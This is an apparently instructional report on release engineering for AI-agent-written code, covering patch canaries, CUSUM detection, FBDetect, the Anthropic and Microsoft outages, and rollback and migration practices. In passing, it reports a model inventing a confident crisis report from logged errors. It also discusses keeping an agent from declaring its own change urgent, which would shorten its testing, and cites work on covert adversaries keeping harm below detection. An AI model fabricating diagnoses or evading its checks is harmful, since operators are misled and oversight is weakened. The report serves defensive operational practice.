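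Rushed patching appears to have caused outages in November 2026. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had disruptions in the same week, as did an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency. Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked these outages to botched patches for flaws that AI had found. Betz (2026) reported in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed real-time security patching.

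The explanation is plausible, but the public evidence is mostly statements by officials and executives, and it lacks the technical detail of Google's account. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, quotes a congressional official who said organisations were pushing through "a lot of patches all at once". AI found the flaws, but this doesn't mean that agents wrote the patches. It is also unclear whether the banks used canaries, which might not have caught faults caused by interactions between many patches.

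Forlini notes that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. Steinhauer compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repair, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

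A rough calculation can show how long to keep a security patch in canary. Suppose the unpatched flaw has a 1% chance per day of leading to an attack that would cost $10 million, so each hour of delay has an expected cost of about $4,200. Suppose also that the patch has a 4% chance of containing a fault that would cost $500,000 if it reached everyone at once, an expected loss of $20,000. A one-hour canary that would catch half of such faults is worthwhile because it saves $10,000, more than the delay costs. Extending it by 12 hours is not worthwhile if that would catch only another 10% of such faults, because the extension would save $2,000 and cost $50,000.

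But once attackers are using the flaw, with a 5% chance of a successful attack per hour, even a five-minute canary costs about $42,000, more than a perfect canary could save. The team should then release the patch immediately, unless it can block the attack another way. For example, switching off the vulnerable page may give the team enough time to run a proper canary.

AWS puts an urgent patch through every stage but shortens the bake times. The patch contains as little code as possible, and very experienced engineers review both the code and the case for urgency. People actively watch the release, and the team holds back other changes, which makes the cause of any new error easier to identify.

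Most patches in a large backlog aren't this urgent. A team can rank them by how easily an attacker could reach each flaw and how much damage an attack would do, then use the fast process only for the top few. An agent may help with the ranking, but it shouldn't be able to declare its own change urgent, since that would let it shorten the canary meant to test its work.

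## Detecting faults after full release, and how long it takes

A fault that passes the canary reaches every user, and it keeps doing harm until someone notices it, finds the change responsible and fixes it. The table divides that period into five parts for the shop's discount fault. The two hours between the finance team noticing the undercharging and the shop stopping it are an assumption.

| Part | Ends when | Discount fault |
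|---|---|---|
| Dormancy | The fault first does harm | About 12 minutes |
| Detection latency | An alarm reveals the harm | 73 hours |
| Tracing | Someone identifies the responsible change | 1 hour |
| Decision | Someone chooses a response | 30 minutes |
| Correction | The fix takes effect | 30 minutes |

Exposure depends on every part except dormancy. At 100 wrong orders an hour, the two hours after the alarm add 200 orders to the earlier 7,205 and $400 to the loss. Dormancy does no harm in itself, but a long one can make the fault harder to trace because the responsible change is no longer recent.

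Silent failures go unnoticed for most of the time they last. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, noticing such a failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. Tests or the next run usually exposed mistakes in the code. The failures that lasted for weeks came from places where no test ran, such as operating system permissions or mismatches between the scheduled jobs and those that actually ran. A crash, by contrast, may set off an alarm within seconds, and most of the harm then happens while people investigate and decide what to do.

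### Thresholds, baselines and change points

The simplest form of anomaly detection is a fixed threshold, such as an alarm when the error rate passes 1%. If the normal rate is 0.1%, a fault could make errors nine times as common without setting off the alarm. Fixed thresholds also work badly for signals that vary with the time of day. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders an hour at midday and 100 at four in the morning. An alarm for fewer than 500 orders an hour would go off every night. Lowering the threshold to 80 would prevent that, but the alarm would then miss a fault that blocked 90% of orders at midday.

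A seasonal baseline solves this by comparing each hour with the same hour on the same weekday in earlier weeks. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before relying on a baseline, then updating it weekly for an agent under active development and monthly or less often for a stable one. This advice is about agents' own behaviour, such as which tools they choose, but baselines for software that agents keep changing also go out of date.

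Updating the baseline lets gradual damage go undetected. Suppose agents release 200 changes a week and each makes the site 0.05% slower. No single change is noticeable, but together they add about 10% a week (1.0005²⁰⁰ = 1.105), and response time doubles in seven weeks. If the team resets the baseline every week, response time never rises more than about 10% above it, so an alarm set at 20% would never sound. The team should therefore keep a second, fixed reference, such as last quarter's response time or an absolute limit.

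Change-point methods detect when a signal's average shifted. They add up weak evidence from many requests, so they can find a small, lasting change that never crosses a threshold. The best known is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

For failed requests, CUSUM keeps a running score. Suppose 0.1% of requests normally fail and the team wants to detect a fault that doubles this to 0.2%. A failure is twice as likely under the fault, so each one raises the score by ln 2, or 0.693. A success is very slightly less likely under the fault, so each one lowers the score by 0.001. The score can't fall below zero:

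*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *L*ₙ)

Here *W*ₙ is the score after *n* requests and *L*ₙ is the amount that the latest request adds or subtracts. In normal operation the score keeps drifting back to zero. Once the fault is live, the score climbs, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold *h*. The sequential test for a canary is similar, but it can end with a pass, while CUSUM has to keep running because the fault could start at any time.

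### Fewer false alarms or faster detection

A higher threshold *h* produces fewer false alarms but delays the detection of real faults. When the score reaches *h*, the requests since it was last zero are *e*ʰ times as likely under the fault as under normal operation, which rarely happens by chance. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (Pepelyshev and Polunchenko, 2015) explains that at least *e*ʰ observations pass on average between false alarms. A team that wants an average of at least γ requests between false alarms can therefore set *h* = ln γ.

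After the fault starts, the score rises on average by *D* per request, where *D* measures how much information each request carries about the fault. The alarm therefore comes after about

delay = ln γ ÷ *D* requests.

In a 1971 paper that *Beyond boundaries* (2024) calls seminal, Gary Lorden showed that when false alarms are very rare, there is a limit to how quickly any detector can catch a change. The shortest achievable delay is roughly the natural log of the average time between false alarms, divided by the information each observation carries. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies this bound to detecting when a language model starts making things up. In that setting each token, roughly a word, carries about 3.5 units of information, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the bound is only 1.3 tokens (ln 100 ÷ 3.5).

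A web request carries far less. With *p*₀ as the normal failure rate and *p*₁ as the faulty one,

*D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln[(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)],

which comes to 0.000387 for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. At 1,000 requests a second, one false alarm a month means one in 2.6 billion requests. The logarithm of that number is 21.7, and dividing by 0.000387 gives 56,000 requests, or 56 seconds. A customer group that sends one request a second makes 2.6 million a month. The logarithm is 14.8, and the delay is 38,200 requests, or 10.6 hours.

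These figures overstate the delay, because the simple threshold is higher than it needs to be. The score can reach the threshold only when a request fails, which normally happens once in 1,000 requests, and most failures don't start a long climb in the score. False alarms are therefore about 4,100 times rarer than the simple rule guarantees. Lowering the threshold to allow one false alarm a month, using Pepelyshev and Polunchenko's more accurate formulas, cuts the delays to about 33 seconds and 4.1 hours. Lorden's result still holds, because it describes the limit of extremely rare false alarms, where a constant factor like 4,100 no longer matters.

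The table uses the more accurate formulas, with one false alarm a month and a detector tuned to each fault.

| Failure rate after the fault (normally 0.1%) | Average delay at 1,000 requests a second | Average delay at 1 request a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 second | About 11 minutes |
| 0.2% | About 33 seconds | About 4.1 hours |
| 0.11% | About 29 minutes | More than 4 days |

Small faults take much longer to detect because information is roughly proportional to the square of the change. Stricter limits on false alarms add little delay. Lowering the limit from one false alarm a month to one a year adds about six seconds at full traffic and 1.8 hours in the small group.

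In practice the delays are often longer. If the monitoring software totals failures once a minute, it can't raise an alarm within a second. The calculation also assumes that requests fail independently and that the team knows the normal failure rate. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) covers the case where the team doesn't know that rate.

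Pepelyshev and Polunchenko warn that tuning a detector to the wrong change can severely delay detection. The score of a CUSUM tuned to a doubling of the failure rate tends to rise only when that rate exceeds about 0.144%. If a fault raises the rate only to 0.14%, the score still tends to fall, and the alarm may not sound for a very long time. A team should run at least two detectors on an important signal, one for large faults and one for small ones. Someone could try to hide a harmful change by keeping its effect small, a problem that *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) analyses.

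### What a canary saves

Detecting a fault takes a similar number of requests whatever share of traffic the change receives. The table compares a fault that doubles the error rate in a 1% canary and after full release. In both cases, the service handles 1,000 requests a second, and people take 15 minutes after the alarm to trace the fault, decide what to do and reverse the change.

| | 1% canary | Full release |
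|---|---|---|
| Time until the alarm | 34 minutes | 33 seconds |
| Requests until the alarm | 20,700 | 32,600 |
| Requests in the next 15 minutes | 9,000 | 900,000 |
| Extra failed requests in total | About 30 | About 930 |

Before the alarm fires, the canary exposes only about a third fewer requests to the fault than the full release does. Nearly all of the reduction comes after the alarm, while people respond. A team that can automatically reverse a change within seconds therefore gains less from a canary for this kind of fault. The canary is still valuable for faults that do serious harm on each request and for faults that only a person can judge.

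### Small regressions at Meta

These delays apply to a single signal, but large companies monitor many. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta system that monitors about 800,000 signals. If each raised one false alarm a month, engineers would get about 27,000 false alarms a day.

FBDetect mainly detects performance regressions, which are changes that make software slower or more expensive to run. It can find increases in processor use as small as 0.005%. Increases this small matter at Meta's size. One of its platforms has about 800 regressions a year, and the smallest tenth of them would together waste around 4,000 servers if undetected.

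A service's total processor use varies too much to reveal such a small change, so FBDetect measures each function, or small unit of code, separately. It regularly samples which functions are running, and a function that appears in eight samples out of 100 accounts for about 8% of processor time. If a function normally accounts for 0.1% of the total, an increase equal to 0.005% of the total raises that function's own processor time by 5%, which is much easier to see. Yoon and colleagues report that reducing noise in ways like this lets FBDetect collect enough data in hours or days, when it could otherwise take weeks to years.

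FBDetect then uses CUSUM and a second statistical method to find points where a signal's average seems to have shifted. In one month on FrontFaaS, Meta's platform for running PHP code, this produced 3.96 million candidates. Most came from temporary problems such as server failures, maintenance and bursts of traffic. Discarding shifts that soon reversed left about one candidate in 365. Further filters remove regular daily or weekly patterns, merge reports with the same cause, and discard cases where programmers only moved work between functions. In a one-month evaluation, developers received 217 reports.

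Checking that a shift lasts adds to the delay. For regressions of 3% on FrontFaaS, FBDetect examines three hours of data and runs every 30 minutes. For regressions of 0.005%, it examines four hours of data and then uses another six to check that the shift persists. For a billing service with only 16 servers, it uses a day of data and a second day to confirm the shift, and even then it looks only for regressions of at least 0.5%.

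Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of the 217 reports. They judged 49 to be real regressions and 21 to be false alarms, 15 of which involved work that had moved between functions. They closed another 123 reports without a verdict and took no action on the remaining 24, so the share of false alarms among all 217 reports could be well above or below the 30% found among those 70.

It is harder to tell how much FBDetect misses, because nobody may notice a small regression that it fails to report. FrontFaaS had four recorded performance incidents in 2023. FBDetect had detected two of them, but developers didn't act in time, and faster detection would have helped only if someone had acted on the reports. In the third, a developer had not connected the relevant signal to FBDetect. The fourth didn't come from a change to code or configuration.

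Yoon and colleagues also compared FBDetect with EGADS, Yahoo's set of anomaly detectors. Only one EGADS method kept its false-positive rate below 2%, and it missed 84% of the real regressions. This comparison favours FBDetect, because all the real regressions came from FBDetect's own reports. Other teams will probably find it more useful to know that almost all simple change-point alarms in Meta's systems are false.

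FBDetect would probably miss the shop's discount fault, because adding two percentages takes about as much processor time as multiplying two prices. So a team still needs the price check.

### Tracing an alarm to one change

When an alarm sounds, the obvious changes to check are those released since shortly before the harm began. If agents release 20 changes an hour and the alarm comes after three hours, there are 60 to check. If it comes after 33 seconds, the faulty change is usually the only recent one. *Learning to Learn to Predict Performance Regressions in Production at Meta* (2022) adds that when regressions are found early, fewer users suffer and nobody has yet built other changes on top of the faulty one.

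CUSUM can shorten the list. The last time the score was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the fault began, so the team can start with changes from around then. This works only if the fault did harm as soon as the change went live. For the Google Cloud outage of June 2025, CUSUM would have pointed to the blank policy that triggered the crashes, not to the faulty code from two weeks earlier.

The team can also search by repeatedly halving the list of suspect changes, as it would with a rejected batch, using a test copy or a small share of traffic. Sixty suspects take six steps (2⁶ = 64), or an hour if each step takes ten minutes. But if each step gives the right answer 95% of the time, all six are right only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The search can also fail if the fault needs two changes together, or if later changes don't work without earlier ones.

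FBDetect ranks suspected code changes by how closely they match the regression. Suppose a function's share of processor time rises from 9% to 14%, and a suspected change edited two related functions. If the share of samples containing either of those two functions rose from 7% to 11%, they account for four of the five percentage points, or 80% of the increase. FBDetect also compares the wording of each change with the details of the regression and looks for other signals that moved at the same time.

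Yoon and colleagues report that FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217 regressions. Developers confirmed that the real cause was among the top three suggestions in 71 of those cases. For the other 142, developers working by hand found only six causes.

An unexplained regression may have no single cause. The researchers also examined 61 confirmed regressions from outside that month for which FBDetect had not identified the cause. Of these, 28 had no clear cause, most often because the regression came from a new feature made up of many changes. Five came from failures in production, and 11 came from changes that FBDetect had no record of. In the other 17, FBDetect had ranked the right change too low or filtered it out. If agents can edit configuration, prompts or stored data as well as code, the provenance record has to cover those edits too, so that a team can trace alarms to them.

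### A month of degraded answers at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults that lasted for weeks in a service with millions of users. Anthropic doesn't attribute them to agent-written code. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs, which gave some users worse answers. Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that the problem ended on 4 September, 30 days later.

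Anthropic says it runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, and releases changes to small canary groups first. But its evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic started investigating only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

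On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Negative reports jumped on the day of the change, but engineers didn't immediately connect the two because they had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes.

The delay formula suggests why the fault was harder to notice at first. Suppose, for illustration, that users complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of misrouted ones. The overall complaint rate then rises from 1% to 1.032% when 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and to 1.64% when 16% are. At 16%, the misrouted share is 20 times as large, but each answer provides about 340 times as much information about the fault. If complaints would reveal the larger fault in an hour, they would take about two weeks to reveal the smaller one.

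A single average would also have hidden that the fault harmed some users more than others. After one message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message, so counting affected users would have shown a much larger problem than counting requests.

Two other faults overlapped with the routing error. A configuration mistake made on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. Anthropic also changed how its software selects words, which exposed a defect in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the defect until engineers removed the workaround. Each fault had different symptoms on different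 hardware, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults appeared.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which works like an invariant check because it needs no baseline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who noticed an apparent lack of unit tests and thought the planned fixes relied too heavily on evaluations. Unit tests might have caught the compiler defect once engineers knew which calculation to test, but would have been less likely to reveal the routing error, which depended on how live traffic moved between servers.

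Similar problems returned in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April to three changes, and a different part of the process accounted for the delay in each case.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. Users soon said that it seemed less intelligent. The company first tried making the setting more visible, then reversed the change on 7 April. It already knew what it had changed, so it probably spent most of the 34 days deciding whether the change was a mistake.

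On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug caused the reasoning to be cleared on every later turn as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

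On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that told Claude to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They reversed the change on 20 April, four days after making it. Overlapping changes like this one are likely to become more common as agents release more changes, and each one makes complaints about the others harder to interpret.

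### AI systems that investigate alarms

AI agents can take over some of the tracing. According to sysdesign-wiki's *FBDetect*, since 2026 Meta has sent regressions FBDetect finds to an "AI Regression Solver" as well as to people.

After finding the bug that made Claude forgetful, Anthropic had two of its models review the pull requests that introduced it, to see if they could spot the fault. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 didn't. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, and the engineers already knew which changes to examine.

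During an incident, the model would also have to rule out the sound changes. If it reviewed 60 changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones, it would flag about three sound changes and, at best, the faulty one. Searching four changes by repeated halving takes two steps, while searching 60 takes six, so the review would still save time. However, the faulty change might not be among the four, especially if the reviewing model misreads the task in the same way as the agent that wrote the code.

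Models can also help detect faults that no rule covers. Wu set up a daily job in which a language model criticises the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a fabricated claim and two bugs in the job itself. It also once reported that text had been cut off when it hadn't, because the model received only a sample of the output.

A more serious risk is that a model invents a convincing cause. In Wu's system, a logging mistake put error messages into notes that a model was supposed to analyse. The model turned them into a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. The errors actually came from a single malformed character in text the system had collected. An agent investigating an incident also reads error messages, so it could easily make the same kind of mistake. A team can test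 the agent's diagnosis by first reversing the suspected change for a small share of traffic and checking whether the errors fall there.

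## Rolling back a change written by an agent

Once a team suspects a particular change, it can stop the harm by switching off a feature flag, diverting traffic to servers that still run the old version, restoring the old version everywhere, or rolling forward with a fix. Rolling forward usually takes longest, because someone first has to understand the fault.

### Four ways to correct a live fault

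The table applies each method to the shop's discount fault, which produces 100 wrong orders an hour. The times are illustrative and start when someone decides to act.

| Method | Time | Further wrong orders | Works only if | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the flag | 1 minute | 2 | The whole change is behind the flag | Nobody has run the old code path recently, and it no longer works |
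| Divert traffic | 1 minute | 2 | Servers with the old version are still running | Those servers can't carry the load |
| Restore the old version | 15 minutes | 25 | The old version can read the new version's data | Sound changes released since then disappear too |
| Roll forward | 90 minutes | 150 | Someone understands the fault | A rushed fix adds a second fault |

A feature flag is the most precise of these tools because, as AWS notes, a team can turn off a faulty feature without rolling back the release. But a flag controls only the code that checks it. If the shop's agent put the new price calculation behind a flag and also edited a rounding function that every page uses, turning off the flag would leave the rounding edit in place. Orders already placed with two discounts would also remain, so the refund page would still have to handle them.

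Changing a flag can also cause an outage, because it can alter behaviour everywhere within seconds. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* reports that Amazon sends flag changes through a separate release pipeline, which can detect a bad change and reverse it automatically.

Diverting traffic requires a second set of servers. In a blue/green deployment, the blue servers run the old version and the green servers run the new one. The team moves traffic to green but keeps blue running for a period called the bake time. According to AWS's *re:Invent 2025* session on deployment pipelines, a single action can then send traffic back to blue immediately. AWS lists doubled infrastructure costs and complex handling of stored data as drawbacks. Frequent releases increase the cost further. If agents release 200 changes a day and the team keeps each previous version running for an hour, about eight old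 versions must run at once (200 ÷ 24 ≈ 8.3). The team could keep only the last version that completed its bake time, but returning to it might undo several changes.

Restoring the old version on the same servers is slower. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes a fast rollback that replaces the code on 33% of the servers at a time, which takes about 15 minutes at five minutes a group. If the servers in each group take no traffic while they change over, the others carry 1.5 times their normal load, so a team that runs its servers close to full capacity can't roll back this quickly.

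At a global scale, even a well-understood rollback can take hours. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes Microsoft's response to a faulty configuration in its Azure cloud service. The company blocked further configuration changes and, at 17:40 UTC, began restoring the last configuration known to work. It restored the configuration in phases to keep the system stable, and the outage ended at 00:05, nearly six and a half hours later.

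Rolling forward is the right choice when the old version can't read the new data or has a security flaw that attackers are already using. The fix still needs tests, review and a canary, even if an agent writes it in five minutes.

The other three methods don't require a diagnosis, and a rough calculation supports the advice, which AWS relays, to limit harm to customers first. Suppose reversing the latest release takes five minutes and finding the cause takes an hour. If the team investigates first, the harm lasts 65 minutes. If it reverses first, and the chance that the latest release is responsible is *p*, the harm lasts on average

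5 + (1 − *p*) × 65 minutes.

Reversing first is faster whenever *p* is more than 1 in 13, or about 8%. The team should therefore reverse first when there are one or two recent releases, but narrow the list first when there are 60 equally likely suspects, because reversing one at random would waste time. The calculation also assumes that the reversal does no harm, which depends mostly on the data.

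### Whether the old version can read the new data

Rollback restores the old code but doesn't change the data that the new code wrote. Suppose the shop's agent also changed how an order records its discounts, from a single word such as "voucher" to a list such as "member, voucher". If the shop then restores the old version, the refund page will receive a list instead of a single word, and it may crash on all 7,205 faulty orders.

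AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* identifies protocol changes as the most common reason that a rollback isn't possible. A protocol change is a change in how programs store data or exchange it with each other. In one example, a new version starts compressing the data it saves to disk. The old version doesn't decompress data when reading it, so rolling back is no longer safe once the first compressed record has been saved.

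Some protocol changes are hard to spot in review. AWS describes two servers that send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running. Each closes the connection if no signal arrives in time. An engineer or an agent then changes the interval to ten seconds by editing a single number. During the release, servers with the old version receive no signal within five seconds and disconnect from servers with the new version. A rollback produces the same mixture of versions, so it isn't safe either.

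AWS releases such a change in two phases. For example, if a service needs to switch from storing data in XML to storing it in JSON, the first phase (Prepare) updates every server to read both formats while still writing XML. The second phase (Activate) switches the servers to writing JSON. A team can safely undo Activate because servers returned to the Prepare version can still read JSON. It can also undo Prepare if no server has written any JSON yet.

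The team can't safely undo both phases once Activate has begun, because the original version can't read JSON. AWS therefore waits between the phases, usually for a few days, until it is confident that it won't need the original version. It also checks that every server has completed Prepare. Many release tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, and a server still running the original version would fail on the first JSON record it read.

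Software can sometimes avoid the two phases. If the old version ignores fields it doesn't recognise and keeps them when it saves a record, a new version can add a field without breaking anything. This doesn't work when a field's name or meaning changes.

### Renaming a database column

Renaming a database column seems trivial but can take several releases. Suppose the shop wants to change `voucher` to `promo_code` in its order database. An agent could do this in one pull request, and the tests would probably pass, because they usually build an empty database with the new name. In production, every server still running the old code would fail as soon as the name changed. Restoring the old code wouldn't help until someone also changed the name back.

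In the safer method, the team expands the database to hold both columns, migrates the data and the code to the new one, and then contracts the database by removing the old one.

| Step | Change | Code reads | Code writes | Does the original version still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expand | Add an empty `promo_code` column | `voucher` | `voucher` | Yes |
| 2. Expand | Release A | `voucher` | Both | Yes |
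| 3. Migrate | Copy old values to `promo_code` | `voucher` | Both | Yes |
| 4. Migrate | Release B | `promo_code` | Both | Yes |
| 5. Contract | Release C | `promo_code` | `promo_code` | No, it finds no voucher on new orders |
| 6. Contract | Delete the `voucher` column | `promo_code` | `promo_code` | No, it crashes |

Copying must wait until every server runs release A. Otherwise, a server still running the original version could record a voucher only in the old column after the copying had passed that order. The copying, which AWS calls backfilling, can take hours. At 1,000 orders an hour, three years of orders come to about 26 million, and copying them at 1,000 a second takes just over seven hours. The team should then count the orders on which the two columns differ, and start release B only when the count is zero.

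Up to step 4, the original version works because `voucher` is always complete. If the team rolls back to it, new orders will fill only the old column, so the team must repeat the copying before trying again.

The original version stops working at step 5, when the code no longer writes to `voucher`. The failure may be silent. Suppose a customer uses a 20% voucher after step 5 and pays $80 for a $100 order. If the team then rolls back to the original version and the customer asks for a refund, the refund page finds the old column empty, treats the order as full price and refunds $100. To make that rollback safe, the team would first have to copy the recent values back to the old column.

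Release B still works after step 5 because it reads the new column, but it fails after step 6 because it writes to a column that no longer exists. The team should therefore leave a long gap before step 6, which is also the only step that deletes data.

With three days of bake time after each release, the rename takes about a week and a half. The shop may reasonably keep the old name. If it wants the change, it should give the agent each step as a separate task, and the rollback tool should record which earlier versions are still safe to restore.

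### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

A change that has been live for a long time can be hard to roll back, even if it alters no database columns. On 12 and 13 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for nearly 24 hours. The faulty change behind the outage had been live since July.

The July change was a fix for the network gateway servers, which handle incoming connections to many Microsoft 365 services. According to buckleyPLANET's *What I'd take from last week's Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's preliminary report, the fix went through the company's staged release process and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But it contained a defect in how parts of a Windows process waited for each other. Under certain loads, the waiting used up a server's processor time and memory until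 the server stopped responding.

Microsoft had run load tests, but often on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. This kind of waiting gets worse with more cores because more tasks compete for the same resource at once, so the newer production machines were more vulnerable than the ones in the laboratory.

According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final account of 20 November, three conditions together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to Exchange's gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says this combination was within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. The preliminary report had blamed the reduced capacity, nearly 14% of the gateway's servers, on an unrelated issue the day before. The correction matters for planning maintenance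 because it means a routine reduction in capacity helped expose the fault.

A routine automatic transfer had moved the Teams traffic at 01:07 UTC on 12 November. Over the next 15 hours, load rose and isolated servers failed, but automatic repairs hid the effects. Microsoft's monitoring detected more connection problems at 16:03, and the company dates the start of the outage to 16:20.

The system then made things worse by diverting traffic from unresponsive servers to healthy ones, which hit the same defect. The failure spread across the gateway in less than two hours, and at the lowest point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If 80% of a service's servers fail and its traffic stays the same, each remaining server has to carry five times its usual load. A separate fault disabled the barriers that should have confined the problem to one part of the network. Exchange was too large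 to move to another gateway, but Teams could move and mostly kept working.

Microsoft paused all other releases at 19:00. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a statement in which executive vice president Charles Lamanna said that the company's usual methods of rollback, flighting (Microsoft's term for staged release) and feature flags "were unable to quickly revert the change" because the defect was several months old.

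Engineers instead rolled forward, with a new update that returned the faulty part of Windows to its earlier code and behaviour. They began releasing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours into the outage, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as they came back, so engineers took groups of them out of service, sometimes more than half a region at a time, to apply the update and restart them. The disruption ended at 16:10. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 the next day, after monitoring the service and clearing the backlog of email.

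Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports that Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause, so the outage is not evidence about the quality of agent-written code. Agents could still make the underlying problem more common. In a codebase that receives 200 changes a week, a three-month-old change has about 2,600 newer ones on top of it. Restoring the version from before that change would remove all of them, including any security patches. The team may also have deleted the change's flag long ago because the change seemed to work.

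buckleyPLANET recommends that incident reviews look back at least 90 days, and that teams find out which old changes still have a working flag. Ninety days before this outage was 14 August, so a team that stopped there would have missed the July change. It may be more useful to look for old changes to the component that is failing, however far back they go. buckleyPLANET also suggests that teams find out when automatic repairs keep fixing the same small failures. In this case, the isolated server failures might have given Microsoft hours of warning.

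*Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic Service Outage* (Giret, 2026) reports that Microsoft is planning changes to let it address major outages within an hour. Doing so for a fault as old as this one would require a way to disable the code without restoring an old release.

### Making agents' changes easy to reverse

Agents can produce changes faster than a team can learn whether each one works, so the team needs to set conditions before the merge. One is that each pull request does a single thing. If the discount change also tidies up the refund page, the team can't reverse one without the other. An automatic check can limit how many files or lines a pull request changes, but size is only a rough guide, since a one-line edit to the signal interval can disconnect servers. The reviewer should also be able to describe the change's purpose in one sentence without using "and".

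New behaviour should be behind a flag that is off by default, so that the team can release the code first and turn on the behaviour later. The tests should run with the flag both on and off, because the old path is useful in an emergency only if it still works. But flags build up quickly. If an agent makes 200 changes a week, each with its own flag, and the team keeps every flag for four weeks, 800 will be live at once, and nobody can test every combination. The team should delete most flags once the change has proved reliable, but keep those that can turn off code the whole service depends on. Microsoft's defect took more than three months to appear, so four weeks isn't always long enough.

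A team should also rehearse the rollback before it allows the release. AWS calls this upgrade-downgrade testing. It installs the new version on about half the servers in a test environment, then on all of them, and then restores the old version in the same steps. Each stage lasts long enough for every function and scheduled job to run at least once.

The test environment has to be able to run the old and new versions side by side. AWS once used a test environment with a single server per service, and another time updated all the test servers at once to save time. In both cases the two versions never ran together, so the tests missed problems that later appeared in production. For an agent-written change, the rehearsal should also create some records with the new version and open them with the old one. This would show that the refund page can't read a list of discounts.

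The rollback tool needs rehearsing too. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* describes an earlier Microsoft outage in which a defect in the release system sent a change to every group of servers at once instead of to a test group. Microsoft tried to reverse the change automatically within minutes, but the same defect had corrupted the data that the rollback needed, so engineers had to reverse it by hand, which took much longer. An ordinary rehearsal might not have caught this, because the data would have been intact, so a team should also practise restoring a version without its release system.

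Finally, the team should limit how many changes an agent can build on one that hasn't completed its bake time, because rolling back a faulty change also means rolling back every change that depends on it. Suppose each change has a 4% chance of being faulty, and the team finds a fault only after the agent has merged a whole chain of dependent changes. For every 1,000 changes merged in chains of ten, reversing the faults would also remove about 162 later changes, most of them sound, compared with about 40 for chains of three. A reasonable starting rule is to allow at most two changes on top of one still in its bake time, and none if that change alters stored data.

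The limit will slow agents down, since some will have to wait or work on something else. The limit matters most for changes that depend on each other's code or data. An unrelated correction to the shop's returns page can go ahead, because the team can reverse the discount change without altering that correction.

### Who may reverse a change and who writes the fix

An automatic rule, the engineer on duty or the agent that wrote the change should be able to start a rollback, as with stopping a canary. The rollback tool should allow this only if it lists the target version as safe. After step 5 of the column rename, for example, the tool should block a rollback to the original version. A person should also approve rolling back a security patch, because that would reopen the flaw.

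Without a block on new releases, one agent might reverse the discount change while another, still following its task list, releases it again. Graphite reports that AWS's release pipelines can block new releases during an incident. The shop should do the same for the affected service and let only a named person lift the block.

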